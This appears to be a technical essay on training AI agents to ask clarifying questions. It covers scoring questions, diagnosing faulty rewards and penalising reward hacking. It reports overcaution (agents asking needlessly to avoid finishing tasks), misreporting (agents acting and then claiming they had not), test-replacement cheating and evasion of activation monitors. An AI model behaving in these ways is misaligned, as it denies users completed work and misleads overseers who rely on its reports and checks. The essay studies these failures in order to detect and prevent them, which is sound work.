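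Self-completion is worse than an ordinary guess because the transcript can look as if the user answered the question. A booking agent might write, "When do you need to arrive? Any time is fine," and then buy the later ticket. Anyone who counts questions would record this as careful behaviour.

If the software treats the invented reply as part of the agent's own message, the reply appears in both versions of the transcript, so the masked-answer test gives it no credit. But if the software mistakes it for the user's reply, a lucky guess could earn a high score. The simplest safeguard is to stop the model's output as soon as it finishes a question and accept replies only from the simulator.

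### Why most questions can still be needless

The agent asks on 87.3% of ambiguous queries and 26.0% of clear ones, but most of its questions may still fall on clear queries because they are much more common. If 16% of queries are ambiguous, as in PACIFIC overall, then 1,000 queries include 160 ambiguous ones and 840 clear ones. The agent would ask on about 140 of the ambiguous queries and 218 of the clear ones. If it asks the same number of questions each time, about 61% of its questions fall on clear queries.

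The same calculation gives quite different results for other versions and models:

| Version | Ambiguous queries with a question | Clear queries with a question | Share on clear queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, Qwen2.5-7B | 140 | 218 | 61% |
| Full method, Qwen2.5-3B | 86 | 150 | 64% |
| Without the bonus, Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 30 | 53% |
| Full method, Zephyr-7B | 114 | 37 | 24% |
| Full method, Gemma-2-9B | 130 | 26 | 17% |

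With the same reward and no special tuning, the Gemma model asked questions on only 3.1% of clear queries, so CIGAsk's reward doesn't inevitably lead to needless questions. How often a model asks them depends on how well it learns to recognise a clear query, though with one run per model, some of the difference between models may be luck.

The problem would look smaller on a balanced test set. If half of the queries were ambiguous and the ask rates stayed the same, only 23% of the main model's questions would fall on clear queries. A designer should therefore estimate how often real tasks call for a question and recalculate this share. For four out of five of its questions to fall on ambiguous PACIFIC queries, the main model would have to ask on no more than about 4% of the clear ones.

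Whether the extra questions are worthwhile depends on the user. With the bonus, the agent asks a question on about 300 more of every 1,000 queries, and overall F1 rises by 0.059. That is about one more correct answer for every five additional queries on which it asks. A user who would rather accept a one in five risk of a wrong answer than be interrupted would be better off without the bonus.

### Should the scorer stay frozen?

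If the model under training scores its own questions, the same question can receive a different score as the model changes. Suppose the model initially gives the 10:40 flight a probability of 0.30 without the reply and 0.90 with it. If training raises the probability without the reply to 0.60, the score for the same exchange falls from 1.10 to 0.41. If training lowers it to 0.10, the score rises to 2.20, although the agent has only become worse at working without the reply.

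CIGAsk compared the two arrangements. Replacing the frozen scorer with the current model cut overall F1 from 0.795 to 0.607, and F1 after asking from 0.768 to 0.359. The ask rate on ambiguous queries fell from 87.3% to 23.3%. The self-scored run also did worse than the version with no information gain, which reached 0.744. Self-scoring therefore seems to have done harm, though a single bad run could produce the same result.

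Miao and colleagues found a similar difference with retrieved medical documents. A 3B agent scored 24.7 out of 100 overall with a frozen scorer and 21.3 when it acted as its own scorer. Nearly all of the gain came from the benchmark it was trained on, and on the other three it averaged 13.0 and 12.9 respectively. A larger frozen scorer added little, and a specialist medical model did no better than a general model less than half its size, so the scorer apparently doesn't need much expertise to recognise useful evidence.

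But self-scoring can work. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* let the model score its own questions, and the reward rose steadily without collapsing. That model only asked questions, while a separate, fixed agent did the task. CIGAsk trains one model to ask and answer, so its predictions of the answer may shift more during training. That could explain the different outcomes, but neither paper tests this explanation.

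A frozen scorer measures what an earlier model would have learned from the reply, so a question can keep earning full credit after the agent no longer needs to ask it. Huang and colleagues found that updating their estimates of question value during training improved results. This doesn't contradict the case for freezing, because they based the updates on the agent's actual task results, which the agent can't improve simply by changing its own predictions. A designer who uses a frozen scorer can also use task results to check occasionally whether high-scoring questions still help the current agent.

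### Masked answers compared with paired rollouts

The masked-answer test takes much less compute because it generates no new continuations. The scorer only reads two versions of each finished transcript, so testing the 400 questions in the earlier example would take 800 readings instead of 6,400 continuations. In the medical system, the scorer made each training step 3.4% longer.

| | Masked-answer test | Paired rollouts |
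|---|---|---|
| What changes | The reply disappears from a finished transcript | The agent continues with or without the question |
| What it measures | How likely the correct result looks to the scorer | How well the agent does |
| What it requires | A known correct result | A way to return to an earlier point and score new attempts |
| Can it use logs of real conversations? | Yes, if the correct result is known | No |

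Deleting the reply from the transcript is the easier test, but it shows only that the reply contained evidence for the correct result in a form the scorer could use. It doesn't show that the agent used the evidence or would have failed without it. If the agent hadn't asked, it might have found the deadline in the user's calendar, and the edited transcript can't show whether it would have.

Evidence from other tasks confirms that useful information doesn't guarantee success. *CIGPO* (2026) added up the information gain in each of 3,972 attempts by agents that read evidence over several turns. The average was 4.06 for correct answers, but still 2.10 for completely wrong ones. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) separates asking for clarification from answering afterwards on PACIFIC itself, and concludes that answering correctly is the bottleneck. An agent with this weakness will keep earning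 rewards for good questions under the masked-answer test while its results barely improve.

A test that takes an intermediate amount of computation reruns the agent itself. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) removes one piece of information and has the model answer again four times. If its answers change, the information influenced them. For an agent that ends with a short answer, this takes only a few brief outputs, and the designer can also check which answers are correct. The test still misses a reply that confirms what the agent would have answered anyway, and an agent that acts through tools would have to redo the rest of its task.

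CLEAT's experiments indirectly compare the two approaches as training rewards. On travel planning, three methods that reward changes in probability scored 43.8, 35.4 and 31.6, all far below CLEAT's 63.7, and two of them also scored below ordinary GRPO. But CIGAsk was not one of the three, and all three normally use the model being trained as the scorer, so the comparison is weak evidence about the frozen version.

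A designer can combine the two tests by scoring every question with the masked-answer test, sorting 400 of them into four equal groups by score, and running paired rollouts on each group. If questions in the highest-scoring group don't improve the agent's results more than those in the lowest, the scores are a poor guide to which questions help.

### Where the test gives the wrong credit

The designer of the test must know the correct result in advance. That is easy for a figure in a table, but hard for a request such as "plan a relaxing weekend", which has many good answers. If the designer lists only one of two equally suitable flights as correct, a reply that leads the agent to the other will lose credit. Using the user's hidden goal as the target avoids this problem in simulation, but real users rarely write down their full goal.

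The test also scores only the questions the agent asked, so an agent that asks one excellent question and misses fifty others could have a perfect average. On PACIFIC, the full method still asked nothing on 12.7% of ambiguous queries, and the information gain does not account for any of them.

A reply can earn credit even if it repeats something already in the context, because the repetition can make a fact easier for the scorer to find. Suppose the noon meeting is in a calendar entry thousands of words back, and the scorer makes little use of it. When the user says "By noon" again, the probability of the right flight might rise from 0.50 to 0.90, for a score of 0.59, even though the question was redundant.

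*Dr. Free* (2026), which trains search agents, suggests a remedy. It compares the probability of the answer given the full evidence with the highest probability under any "shortcut" context. A designer could adapt this by copying the calendar entry to the end of the masked transcript. If the probability then rises to 0.88 without the user's reply, the reply's score falls to ln(0.90 ÷ 0.88), or about 0.02. The designer would first have to find the relevant passage, but the check for redundant questions already finds it.

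Gaps in a frozen scorer's knowledge can also carry over to the agent, as Miao and colleagues warn about medical knowledge. If the scorer has not learned that a passenger with a wheelchair may need a longer connection, the agent will earn no reward for a reply that mentions the wheelchair, and training may discourage the question that prompted it.

The score also depends on the quality of the simulator's replies. CIGAsk's main results use GPT-4o as the simulator, which had access to the user's intended meaning and gave cooperative replies. With a 7B simulator, F1 fell only slightly, to 0.783, but with a 3B simulator it fell to 0.677, and the ask rate on ambiguous queries dropped to 46.2%. That fits the audit in which the 3B simulator's replies rarely matched the user's intent. The paper did not test the agent with real users. Its largest model had 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear how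 much a stronger model would gain from this kind of training.

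## Telling the pathologies apart during training

Paired rollouts and the masked-answer test measure the value of individual questions. During training, the designer also needs to know which habits the agent is forming. The ask rate alone can't show this, because it rises both when the agent asks more escape-hatch, formulaic or redundant questions and when it learns to ask when a fact is missing. The designer therefore needs to test each checkpoint (a saved copy of the agent) on the same tasks and record several measures.

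### A fixed set of matched tasks

Training batches vary in difficulty, so a harder batch can raise the ask rate even if the agent hasn't changed. For a fair comparison, the designer can set aside about 200 pairs of tasks that the agent never trains on. The two tasks in each pair are identical except that one lacks a fact. For the Boston traveller, the complete request might end "I have to be there by noon", and the incomplete one would omit that sentence. The agent should book at once if it has the deadline and ask for it otherwise.

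Deleting a fact from a task doesn't guarantee that the agent needs to ask for it. When Pu and colleagues removed one piece of information from online-tool tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 still succeeded at least once in three attempts on 60.5% of them, though their set deliberately included some harmless deletions. The designer should run the untrained agent on each task with and without the fact, with asking disabled, and keep the pairs where it usually succeeds with the fact and fails without it. A third version, with the deleted fact (such as a deadline) placed in the user's calendar, would test whether the agent looks things up before it asks.

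*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark that uses matched tasks on a larger scale, with 263 pairs in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in each pair differ by one change to the request, the data or the tools. The agent should act on one and hold back on the other, either by refusing or by asking. For example, one request is to find the boarding-pass email for booking STN-48291 and save the ticket. The other leaves out the booking number, and the inbox contains several plausible emails.

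An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so always acting scores 0% and so does always refusing. An agent that acts with probability *p* whatever the request says passes *p*(1 − *p*) of the pairs on average, which is never more than 25%. These are some of the results:

| Model | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
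| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The top two models tie on the combined score for pairs but have opposite weaknesses, so a designer should also record how often a model acts when the task calls for it and how often it holds back when it should. Success on ordinary tasks barely predicts restraint. Within each model, passing the version that called for action went with a very slightly lower chance of holding back on the other version (an average correlation of −0.10).

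Liu and colleagues checked what each agent did as well as what it wrote. In 2.6% of attempts where the agent should have held back, it took the action and then reported that it hadn't. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A monitor should therefore credit an agent with asking first only if its question came before the action it concerns.

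The benchmark gives equal credit for refusing and for asking a question, and the task ends after either one. It can't show whether the question was good or whether the agent would have used the answer.

### What to record at each checkpoint

The designer should keep the prompt, tools, simulator and judge the same throughout the run, and record these measures on the matched tasks:

- the ask rate on complete and incomplete tasks, separately
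- the share of complete tasks that the agent leaves undone
- the share of questions that are redundant, using the saved-context test, and the share that are generic
- the effective number of different wordings
- how often the agent's action follows the user's answer
- the success rate with asking disabled, on both versions
- each part of the reward, separately.

The designer can measure whether the agent uses answers by running an incomplete task twice and changing only the simulator's reply. If the agent chooses the same ticket after "By noon" and after "Any time, I just want the cheapest", the answer made no difference.

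The ablations in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* show why one measure isn't enough. The paper subtracts the ask rate on clear queries from the ask rate on ambiguous ones. Removing the information-gain term hardly changed this gap, although the agent's answers after a question got worse. The gap measures how well the agent chooses when to ask, not whether its questions help. An agent that asks on 90% of ambiguous queries and 30% of clear ones also has the same gap as an agent that asks on 60% and 0%, although users would experience them very differently.

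An agent that asks more often doesn't necessarily succeed more often. In the office-work sessions run by Gulati and colleagues, GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its questions tended to be more specific. But it succeeded in 3% of sessions, and Claude in 11%. The models differ in other ways, so the questions may not explain the gap. *PACT* plots the improvement after each question alongside the ask rate, and also finds that frequent asking doesn't reliably bring steady gains.

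The ask rate is even less informative when a task lacks several facts, because one question is enough to count the task as asked. Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, offer two rates that suit such tasks:

stop-when-done = the chance that the agent stops, given that it has everything it needs

ask-when-not-done = the chance that it asks, given that something is still missing.

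A program can calculate both from the transcript if the designer has listed the facts each task requires. Levy and colleagues applied them to an agent that searches documents and found that it learned what to ask more easily than when to stop.

### Four invented runs

The log below is invented. It follows four runs that start from the same agent, each with a different fault in its reward:

- Run A deducts 3 points for a wrong booking but nothing for ending on a question.
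- Run B uses a reward model that slightly prefers replies containing a request for permission.
- Run C uses a judge that scores questions without seeing the conversation.
- Run D deducts 0.5 per question, far more than its users would give up to avoid one.

Each checkpoint attempts 200 matched pairs. The last column shows success on complete tasks with asking disabled.

| Run and step | Asks, incomplete | Asks, complete | Complete tasks left undone | Redundant questions | Effective wordings | Answers followed | Success without asking |
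|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 0 | 40% | 10% | 3% | 12% | 31 | 72% | 70% |
| A, 100 | 62% | 35% | 27% | 30% | 22 | 65% | 71% |
| A, 300 | 96% | 91% | 84% | 38% | 14 | 22% | 69% |
| B, 100 | 58% | 37% | 2% | 11% | 6.2 | 41% | 74% |
| B, 300 | 95% | 92% | 2% | 9% | 1.6 | 12% | 83% |
| C, 100 | 61% | 34% | 3% | 44% | 29 | 74% | 75% |
| C, 300 | 94% | 90% | 2% | 78% | 33 | 76% | 82% |
| D, 100 | 21% | 4% | 2% | 10% | 27 | 73% | 76% |
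| D, 300 | 3% | 1% | 1% | – | – | – | 84% |

In runs A, B and C, the overall ask rate climbs from 25% to more than 90%. A reader who saw only that curve could not tell the runs apart or rule out that the tasks had become harder. Measuring the rate separately on complete and incomplete tasks shows that all three agents now ask whether or not they need to. If the rate had risen only on incomplete tasks, the same curve could have meant that the agents had improved.

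The three differ in the other columns. By step 300, the agent in Run A leaves 84% of complete tasks undone, yet it succeeds on 69% of them when it can't ask, so it still has the skill and is using questions to avoid the work. The agent in Run B finishes its tasks, but its questions now use only one or two wordings and it mostly ignores the replies. In Run C the wording stays varied and the agent uses the replies, but 78% of its questions ask for something it already had or could have looked up.

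These differences are visible by step 100, when the ask rates are still within a few points of each other. They don't separate the runs perfectly, because redundant questions also rise in Run A, where an agent may avoid acting by asking the user to confirm a known fact.

Run D needs a further test because its ask rate has fallen on both versions, which could mean that the agent has learned to find the missing facts itself. Suppose it succeeds on 31% of incomplete tasks without asking and on 74% when the designer makes it ask one question. In that case, asking still helps, so the agent has learned help-avoidance.

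Tracking each part of the reward separately also helps tell these failures apart. Average reward can rise during any of them, as it does when an agent collapses into abstaining. Suppose the average in Run C rises from 0.57 to 0.99, while the task part rises from 0.55 to 0.63 and the question part from 0.02 to 0.36. About four-fifths of the apparent progress then comes from the judge's scores for the questions.

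| What changed | What to measure next | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking rises only on incomplete tasks | Success with and without asking | If asking helps, the agent is learning. If not, check for vague questions and ignored answers |
| Asking rises on both versions, and tasks go undone | Success on complete tasks with asking disabled | High: escape-hatch asking. Low: the agent lacks the skill |
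| Asking rises on both versions, and tasks get done | Redundant share and effective wordings | Many redundant questions: poor checking of the context. Few wordings: a formula |
| Asking falls on incomplete tasks | Success when the agent must ask once | If it improves by more than the question costs, help-avoidance. If not, the agent may ask badly or no longer need the answer |
| Ask rates hold steady, but reward for questions rises | Generic share, and questions per turn | More of either: the agent is exploiting the simulator or the judge |

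### How much of a change is noise?

If an agent asks on 10% of 200 tasks, the standard error of that rate is

√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 200) = 0.021,

or about 2 points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 6% to 14%. Suppose the next checkpoint asks on 14%. With two separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 3.2 points and the 4-point rise would mean little.

Using the same 200 tasks both times makes the comparison more precise. A rise from 10% to 14% means the agent asked on 28 tasks instead of 20. If it started asking on 12 tasks and stopped on 4, the standard error of the change is √(16 − 8² ÷ 200) ÷ 200, or 2.0 percentage points. The 4-point rise is then about twice its standard error, which is large enough to investigate.

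Measures based on questions are noisier because the agent may ask few questions. In Run D, it asks on only eight of the 400 tasks at step 300, so these measures are blank in the log for that step. Even with 50 questions, a redundant share of 10% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

Results on individual tasks are unreliable. When Liu and colleagues ran their benchmark three times, GPT-5.5 gave inconsistent results on 16% of the tasks where it should have held back, and Kimi K2.5 on 37%, but their scores on pairs varied by only about 3 points. False alarms also build up over a long run. Eight measures at 20 checkpoints make 160 comparisons, and about eight of those would differ by two standard errors by chance. The designer can wait for a change to appear at two checkpoints in a row, or repeat the test, before stopping a run.

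### When a person should read the transcripts

Several of these measures depend on a model as a judge. The judge in *AGENTABSTAIN* disagreed with the majority of three human annotators on only 4 of 200 responses. In all four, it labelled the response as showing restraint when the majority did not, so averaging over more responses would not have cancelled out the errors.

Small disagreements between judges can add up when a score requires two correct verdicts. Liu and colleagues had three judges score the same responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its score on pairs was 55.1%, 59.4% or 64.2%, depending on the judge. A designer who changed judges halfway through a run could mistake that 9-point range for an effect of training. If the judge has to change, the new one should rescore the earlier checkpoints.

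I would have a person read 50 random transcripts before training and another 50 at a few checkpoints, including some in which the agent asked nothing. A habit that appears in 5% of transcripts has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 50. I would also have someone read transcripts when two measures disagree, or when reward rises while task success stays flat.

How often readers agree depends on what they are asked to judge. In the study by Levy and colleagues, two people agreed 88% of the time on whether a question addressed a need that the request hadn't stated, but only 68% of the time on which of two questions was the better one to ask. It is therefore more useful to ask a reader "Does this ask for the missing arrival time?" than "Is this a good question?"

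### Turning a diagnostic into a penalty

Once a measure has exposed a bad habit, the obvious next step is to penalise it. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automated this step in October 2026. In their main experiment, a model plays a counsellor, and its reward comes from a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. The method works alongside the training:

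1. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent rollouts with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour.
2. It can add one new penalty, provided that it finds the habit in replies to at least two different prompts.
3. A smaller model checks every rollout against the current list, and each match deducts 0.5.
4. A penalty comes off the list when no sampled rollout triggers it any more.

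The method added a penalty at step 37 for stacked questions, meaning two or more separate questions in one turn. It added penalties for offering the patient a menu of options at step 97 and for wrapping questions in hedging phrases at step 112. Measuring only the ask rate would not have revealed these habits, since the agent could develop them while still asking on the same number of turns.

When training used the reward model alone, the reward score kept rising, but quality on a separate counselling benchmark, scored from 1 to 6, peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.39. With the added penalties, quality peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84. Two other judges rescored the same conversations and found the same pattern. By the end of training, replies from the unpenalised model contained more than four of the listed habits on average, compared with fewer than two for the penalised model.

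Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 examples that ranked good replies without the habits above replies with them, then trained again. Quality still rose and then fell, and most of the habits that appeared were new, so developers still need to watch for other faults after correcting the known ones.

By my count, five of the list's 20 penalties, added at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177, concern explanations that the patient didn't request. Either the habit kept returning in a new form, or the check for duplicates missed some overlaps, in which case a single passage could lose 0.5 several times. If a reward on questions uses such a list, a person should review it as it grows.

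Baldo and colleagues say that one stacked question is not necessarily harmful and that stacking becomes a problem when it spreads to many different situations. But their penalty applies to every instance, so it discourages useful bundles of questions too, as a strict limit of one question per turn does. The method acts only after a habit has appeared in several rollouts, so it can't prevent one from starting.

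### Penalising or filtering

The designer can filter a flagged rollout out of training instead of penalising it. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group book the right flight, and a judge mistakenly gives four of them a bonus for a redundant question. Filtering out those four leaves four equal rewards, so training neither encourages nor discourages the redundant question. A penalty larger than the bonus would discourage it.

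The direct comparisons of penalties and filtering come from experiments on cheating, not asking for help, so they are only an analogy. *Steering RL Training* (2025) used coding problems that a small model could appear to solve by replacing the tests. With perfect detection, both approaches almost eliminated the cheating. With less accurate detectors, penalties stopped it more often, while filtering did slightly less damage to the model's coding. Cheating broke out in four filtered runs and one penalised run. In one of the filtered runs, the detector discarded more than half of the rollouts, which gave the cheating it missed more influence over training. Each setting had only three runs.

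*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, November 2026) followed this up with ten runs per setting. It tested a language-model judge and a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Ordinary penalties based on either one failed in most runs on the coding problems. Weak penalties did nothing, while stronger ones suppressed more cheating but could come to dominate the reward. Under the strongest penalty, 40% of runs degenerated until the model gave only wrong answers. Filtering with the probe stopped the model from learning to change its internal activity to avoid detection, though some runs still cheated. Filtering with the judge brought no benefit.

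A detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked. Simulated detectors that made random errors 30% of the time did at least as well as real detectors with equal or higher accuracy. A real detector makes the same mistakes repeatedly, so the model can learn their pattern, which it can't do with random errors.

A short calculation shows what this means for questions. Suppose a needless question gains *b* in reward and the detector catches a share *r* of such questions. A useful question gains *v*, and the detector wrongly flags a share *f* of those. The penalty *d* then has to satisfy

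*b* ÷ *r* < *d* < *v* ÷ *f*.

With *b* at 0.3, *r* at 60%, *v* at 0.4 and *f* at 10%, any penalty between 0.5 and 4 discourages needless questions without suppressing useful ones. If the agent's questions change during training so that *r* falls to 20% and *f* rises to 30%, the penalty would have to be both above 1.5 and below 1.33, so no penalty would work, even though the detector looked adequate at the start. The designer should therefore have people relabel a sample of questions during training and recalculate both limits.

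On this evidence, penalties suit precisely defined habits that a program can partly check for, such as asking the same question twice or asking for a fact when the agent could have quoted the passage that contains it. For looser judgements, such as whether a question is too vague, filtering is safer than a penalty, and only recording the result is safer still.

### Measures to keep out of the reward

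When a measure becomes part of the reward, training pushes the agent to improve it by any available means. A fall in flagged questions can mean that the agent has stopped asking them or that the detector now misses them. Only a measure not used in training can show which has happened. Baldo and colleagues could see that quality was falling because their benchmark was not part of the reward.

A second judge is only a limited safeguard. In three of the runs by Wong and colleagues, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30–34% on the same outputs. The outside measure should therefore be of a different kind, such as a program that checks which ticket the agent bought, or a person reading transcripts.

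Some of the measures above would also do harm if used as rewards. Rewarding varied wording would teach the agent to paraphrase "Shall I go ahead?" Rewarding it for following answers could make it obey a mistaken reply instead of pointing out a conflict. Success with asking disabled shows what the agent can do without help, but rewarding that success on incomplete tasks would encourage guessing.

A measure used to choose between checkpoints also stops being an independent test of the one chosen. If 20 equally good checkpoints each have a score with a standard error of 2 points, and their errors are independent, the best of them will look nearly 4 points better than average by luck. The designer can set aside a second set of matched pairs and use it only once, on the agent chosen for release.
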